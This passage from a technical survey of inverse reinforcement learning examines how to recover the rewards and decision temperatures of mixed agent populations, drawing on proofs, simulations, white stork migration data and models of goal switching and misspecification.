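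The theorem doesn't require any single decision to distinguish the types, so it covers populations with overlapping routes. The first of the proof's two parts assumes infinitely long trajectories. Each agent's state and action frequencies then converge to long-run values. Dividing how often an agent takes an action in a state by how often it visits that state gives its policy, which determines its reward and temperature. The share of agents whose frequencies converge to the same values is the weight of that combination of reward and temperature.

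The second part of the proof shows that a finite trajectory length is enough. One can calculate the probability of a trajectory by updating a list of KH|S| numbers, one for each combination of reward, temperature and current state. Comparing two models takes a list twice as long. The lists that trajectories up to a given length can produce span a space. Each additional step adds at least one dimension to this space until a step adds none, and after that no later step can add any. The space starts with one dimension and cannot have more than 2KH|S|, so it stops growing within 2KH|S| − 1 steps. Two models that agree up to that length therefore agree at every length, and the first part of the proof applies.

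For a grid of 80 cells with two rewards and two temperatures, the bound is 639 steps. In simulations on such a grid, much shorter trajectories were enough to estimate the rewards. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 300 trajectories each, with true temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. The label score is the adjusted Rand index for all four reward-temperature combinations. The reward error is a root-mean-square difference, on a scale where each true reward has size 1.

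| Actions per trajectory | Label score | Reward error | Estimated temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.117 | 0.46 and 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.50 and 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.045 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.017 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.011 | 0.50 and 1.50 |

With 100 actions, less than a sixth of the bound, the estimated rewards were accurate, although many individual labels were wrong. Even with ten actions, the estimated temperatures looked accurate on average, but individual estimates of the higher temperature had a standard deviation of 0.41. The bound has to cover every possible set of rewards, while the rewards here were weighted sums of four known features, so the model had only 11 free parameters.

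Longer trajectories did not always reduce the error. With three rewards and two temperatures, the average reward error was 0.067 at 100 actions and 0.179 at 2,000, and its standard deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.24. This is probably because some runs stopped at poor local maxima, which are harder to escape when trajectories are long. Zhu and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximization from many starting points arranged around the pooled reward, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

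The Bayesian information criterion chose both K and H correctly in 90% to 100% of runs across five simulated populations, with 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions. Every wrong choice had one reward or one temperature too many. The method also worked when one combination was missing, a case the theorem does not cover. The average estimate of that combination's weight was 0.0018 when the true weight was zero, and 0.0197 when it was 0.02.

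### Can extra rewards stand in for temperatures?

Zhu and colleagues prove that an observer who ignores temperature cannot make up for it by increasing the number of rewards from K to KH. When H is at least 2 and trajectories have the length given above, a mixture of KH different rewards at one common temperature can never produce the same data as K rewards that are each paired with all H temperatures.

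This holds only because all the rewards must have size 1. If their sizes can vary, dividing each reward by each temperature and setting the common temperature to 1 gives KH rewards that reproduce the data exactly. Ordinary methods with a fixed temperature leave the size of the reward free, so they can represent such a population, though they need extra parameters. The theorem is a concern for methods that fix both the temperature and the reward size.

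The simulations compare TRAIL-IRL with a mixture that fixes both. Each had the same number of components and 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions.

| Rewards and temperatures | Label score, TRAIL-IRL | Label score, one temperature | Reward error, TRAIL-IRL | Reward error, one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
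| 3 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The scores for the single temperature are almost exactly what a method would get by grouping the agents perfectly by reward and ignoring temperature. With two rewards and two temperatures, for example, that grouping scores 0.5. The surplus rewards apparently did nothing useful. In a similar population, a third and a fourth reward each worsened the information criterion by 22.8, exactly the penalty for their extra parameters, so neither improved the fit. The large reward errors therefore seem to come mainly from spare components that match no group of agents. A mixture with rewards of any size would have been a fairer comparison.

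### The storks

Zhu and colleagues applied the model to the autumn movements of white storks tagged in south-west Germany. They used 140 trajectories from 79 birds, and each trajectory followed one bird from August to October of one year. They recorded one location a day on a grid of 7,893 cells, each 20 km wide. The actions were to stay or to head in one of eight compass directions. They estimated the transition probabilities from all the birds together. Each reward was a weighted sum of five features: the expected east–west and north–south position on the next day, the squares of both, and whether the bird stayed in its cell.

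The best model by the information criterion had four rewards and three temperatures, 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05. Birds with the first reward headed south-west and covered about 46 km a day. Those with the second went the same way with more stops, at about 29 km a day. The third group mostly stayed in the north, and 93.5% ended the season above 35°N. The fourth went furthest, reaching about 18°N on average.

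The evidence that temperature varies is much stronger than the evidence for exactly four rewards. The best model with a single temperature was 179 points worse on the criterion, while a model with three rewards and three temperatures was only 1.75 points worse than the one with four. A model with one reward and four temperatures did about as well as one with three rewards and one temperature.

The model did not use age, so age can serve as an independent check on the groups. The average age was 0.17 years in the first group and 2.40 in the group that stayed north. After adjusting for sex and calendar year, each extra year of age raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by 10.8 percentage points. This agrees with earlier findings that young storks usually migrate and many older ones do not.

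Nobody knows the storks' true rewards, so age can support the grouping but not the learned rewards. The theorem doesn't support them either, because its bound for 12 combinations and 7,893 cells is 189,431 steps, and the average trajectory had 74. The theorem also requires all 12 combinations to occur, but three had almost no birds. The six trajectories assigned to the fourth reward were all at the highest temperature.

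The meaning of the temperatures is also uncertain. A bird that responds to weather, food or other birds will seem to act randomly if the reward leaves these out, so a high temperature may reflect missing features. Zhu and colleagues found that birds with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead on the route, and connect this with research in which storks at the front of a flock search for rising air. These birds may instead be ahead because they move more. Eight of the nine actions are moves, so a bird that chooses more randomly stays put less often, and in the second and third groups, birds with higher temperatures did cover more ground each day.

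### Different planning horizons

Agents may also differ in patience. If an agent has discount factor γ' but the observer assumes γ, the observer's inferred reward is, apart from potential shaping,

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ' − γ) E[V(s')],

where V is the agent's own value function. To derive this, write the formula for compatible rewards once with each discount factor, use the same V in both, and subtract. A more patient agent than the observer assumes appears to enjoy any action that leads somewhere good. A less patient one appears to dislike such actions.

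On the modified route, saying yes leads to the second decision with probability 0.9, and saying no leads there with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent gets 1.39 more from saying yes, values reaching the second decision at D = 1.13, and cares about nothing after that. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it says yes 90% of the time. A second agent with the same reward and temperature but a discount factor of 0.5 says yes 86% of the time. An observer who knows D but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for both agents infers that the second agent gets only 1.03 more from saying yes.

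Agents that share a reward but differ in patience look like two types, as they do when they differ in temperature. With patience, however, the two recovered rewards are generally not multiples of each other, so the observer has no obvious reason to merge them.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and learns the reward together with each agent's discount factor. In their survey of related methods, Zhu and colleagues note that the paper describes the set of rewards that fit and shows the reward is unique under certain conditions. The method does not sort unlabelled trajectories, so an observer of a mixed population would first have to separate the policies.

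The observer could then test whether two types differ only in patience. If they share a reward, their policies must satisfy the earlier equation for two environments, now with unknown discount factors. With 25 states and nine actions, this gives 225 equations for 50 values and two discount factors. The equations are linear for any fixed pair of discount factors, so the observer can try a grid of pairs and look for one that fits. Types with unrelated rewards will usually fail this test. However, several pairs of discount factors may fit, and each gives a different shared reward.

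### When goals change midway

If an agent can change its goal, G(τ) is no longer a sum of K products. It becomes a sum over every possible sequence of goals:

G(τ) = Σ P(k_0, …, k_{T−1}) Π_t π_{k_t}(a_t|s_t).

The first factor is the probability of the goal sequence, which may depend on the states visited. With three goals and 20 actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible goal sequences.

A method that assumes fixed types may give no indication that agents are switching types. In the running example, suppose each agent keeps its type after each decision with probability 1/2, and otherwise draws a new one with the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The hand calculation for three decisions still finds two types with weights 0.6 and 0.4. These types fit the data perfectly, but the rewards they imply, measured as advantages of yes at a temperature of 1, are wrong.

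| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, true | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Type A, recovered | 1.15 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Type B, true | −1.39 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| Type B, recovered | −0.36 | −0.85 | −0.04 |

The calculation groups the agents by their type at the second decision. Given that type, the three answers are independent, so the data are a mixture of two product distributions. But 20% of the agents who are type A at the second decision were type B at the first, so the policy recovered for type A at the first decision is a blend of both types' policies. Type B seems almost indifferent at the third decision for the same reason.

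A fourth decision at which the types differ would reveal the error. If Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between decisions i and j, then C₁₂C₃₄ = C₁₃C₂₄ when types are fixed. With this amount of switching, C₁₂C₃₄ is four times C₁₃C₂₄, because an agent's choices become less correlated as the decisions get further apart.

Switching also changes what an observer can learn from long trajectories. If every agent keeps switching among the same goals by the same rule, all agents have the same long-run frequencies of states and actions. The first part of the proof for TRAIL-IRL then fails, and so does sorting whole trajectories. The mixing weights now describe how much of its time each agent spends on each goal, rather than groups of agents.

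### Switching that depends on the place

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) allows an agent to switch reward functions in any state. One example is a driver who plans to take the motorway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. The method learns the reward functions along with τ(j,s,k), the probability of switching from reward j to reward k in state s.

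The method avoids listing the sequences by working through the trajectory one step at a time. Let α_t(k) be the probability of the agent's actions up to time t together with its having goal k at that time, leaving out the environment's factors. Then

α_t(k) = π_k(a_t|s_t) Σ_j α_{t−1}(j) τ(j,s_t,k).

Each step needs only K² multiplications. A similar backward pass gives the probability of each goal at each step, given the whole trajectory. These probabilities replace the responsibilities in expectation-maximization. The M-step is again a set of weighted IRL problems, but each decision now has its own weight, so one trajectory can contribute to several rewards. After fitting, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of goals, which divides the trajectory into segments.

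Estimating a separate set of switching probabilities for every state would take too much data, and there would be no data for states that no agent visited. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also let the probabilities depend on observed features of the state, such as a toll, so that the number of unknowns grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. They report that on synthetic and real data, their method outperformed the fixed-type EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which is a special case of theirs.

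In their model, agents switch goals but do not plan for it. Each policy is optimal for an agent that will keep its current reward forever. A driver who expects to change plans might stay in the lane nearest the exit, and the inferred reward function would then include a preference for that lane.

### Switching that depends on the past

A rule that looks only at the current goal and state cannot describe an animal that stops drinking because it has had enough. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what it has seen. At each step it gives a weight f_k to each goal. The probability of goal k at that step is then

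f_k π_k(a_t|s_t) / Σ_j f_j π_j(a_t|s_t).

The model treats the goals at different steps as independent once the network's weights are known, so with K goals, each step needs about K calculations rather than K². The M-step fits the network and solves K weighted IRL problems separately. An earlier method, SWIRL, instead combines past states with the current one. With 127 states, including even one previous state requires 16,129 combined states.

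Sheng and colleagues first tested the model on a small grid where a simulated agent became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. They measured how far the values under each learned reward were from the true values. For the reward behind giving up, the model's average error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for a method whose goals follow a Markov chain and 6.74 for a single reward. For the original goal, the single reward did best, with an error of 2.06, compared with 2.40 for the model and 2.51 for the Markov chain method.

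They then fitted the model to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals (K = 3), the model found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance, and one with no clear target, which they interpret as exploration. Its average test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. In videos of people operating a robot arm, four goals corresponded roughly to approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

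The likelihoods may overstate how well the model predicts actions. In the grid and labyrinth experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the weights on the goals can already reflect the action being scored. If one goal always led left and another always led right, a network could get a perfect score without predicting anything by putting all its weight on the goal that matches the action. This may help explain why the likelihood for the robot data was still rising at K = 6. Sheng and colleagues settled on four goals because larger numbers gave segments too short to interpret.

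A flexible rule for switching can also make it impossible to tell whether agents switch goals at all. Suppose every agent picks a goal afresh before each action, choosing each type's goal with the probability that a fixed-type agent with the same earlier states and actions would be of that type. In the running example, an agent that said yes at the first decision then picks type A's goal with probability 0.87 and type B's with probability 0.13. Among these agents, the predicted share saying yes at the second decision is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.74, the same as in the original population. The predictions also match at every later step, so agents that keep picking new goals can produce exactly the same data as a population of agents with fixed goals. The rewards are the same in both accounts. To choose between them, the observer has to limit how goals can change, for instance by assuming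 that switches are rare.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

In all these cases, the question is whether an observer with a wrong model of behaviour will still infer the right reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this question in general by comparing the model the observer assumes with the process that actually produces the behaviour. The assumed model is robust to the difference if every reward inferred with it is close to the agent's real one, meaning that the two rank policies in nearly the same way.

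A wrong temperature passes this test. Setting it to 1 when it is really 2 halves the inferred reward but doesn't change how it ranks policies. This is still true if each agent has its own temperature, but not if an agent's temperature varies from state to state. If an agent is careful at junctions and careless in corridors, the inferred reward will give too little weight to what happens in corridors relative to junctions.

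Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are not robust to even small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The formula for planning horizons shows why the error in the reward can be large even when γ' − γ is tiny. The error is (γ' − γ) E[V(s')], and nothing limits how much V differs between states.

Suppose an agent on the modified route has a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and a strong aversion to the second decision (D = −500). It still says yes at the first decision 90% of the time, because yes immediately gains it 362. An observer who knows D but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers a gain of 358. An agent with that gain and the true discount factor would say yes only 14% of the time. The example is extreme, because a large gain almost cancels a large loss, but the observer cannot rule out such cases from the policy alone.

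A mistake in the observer's transition probabilities has the same effect. The error in the reward is γ(E[V(s')] − Ê[V(s')]), where E is the average over the true next states and Ê is the average under the observer's model.

These errors do not cancel when the observer compares types, because each type has its own V. Suppose two types get the same immediate reward from saying yes, but one likes the second decision (D = 10) and the other dislikes it (D = −10). An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 overestimates the first type's advantage of yes by 0.8 and underestimates the second's by 0.8, so the two types appear to disagree about an action they value equally.
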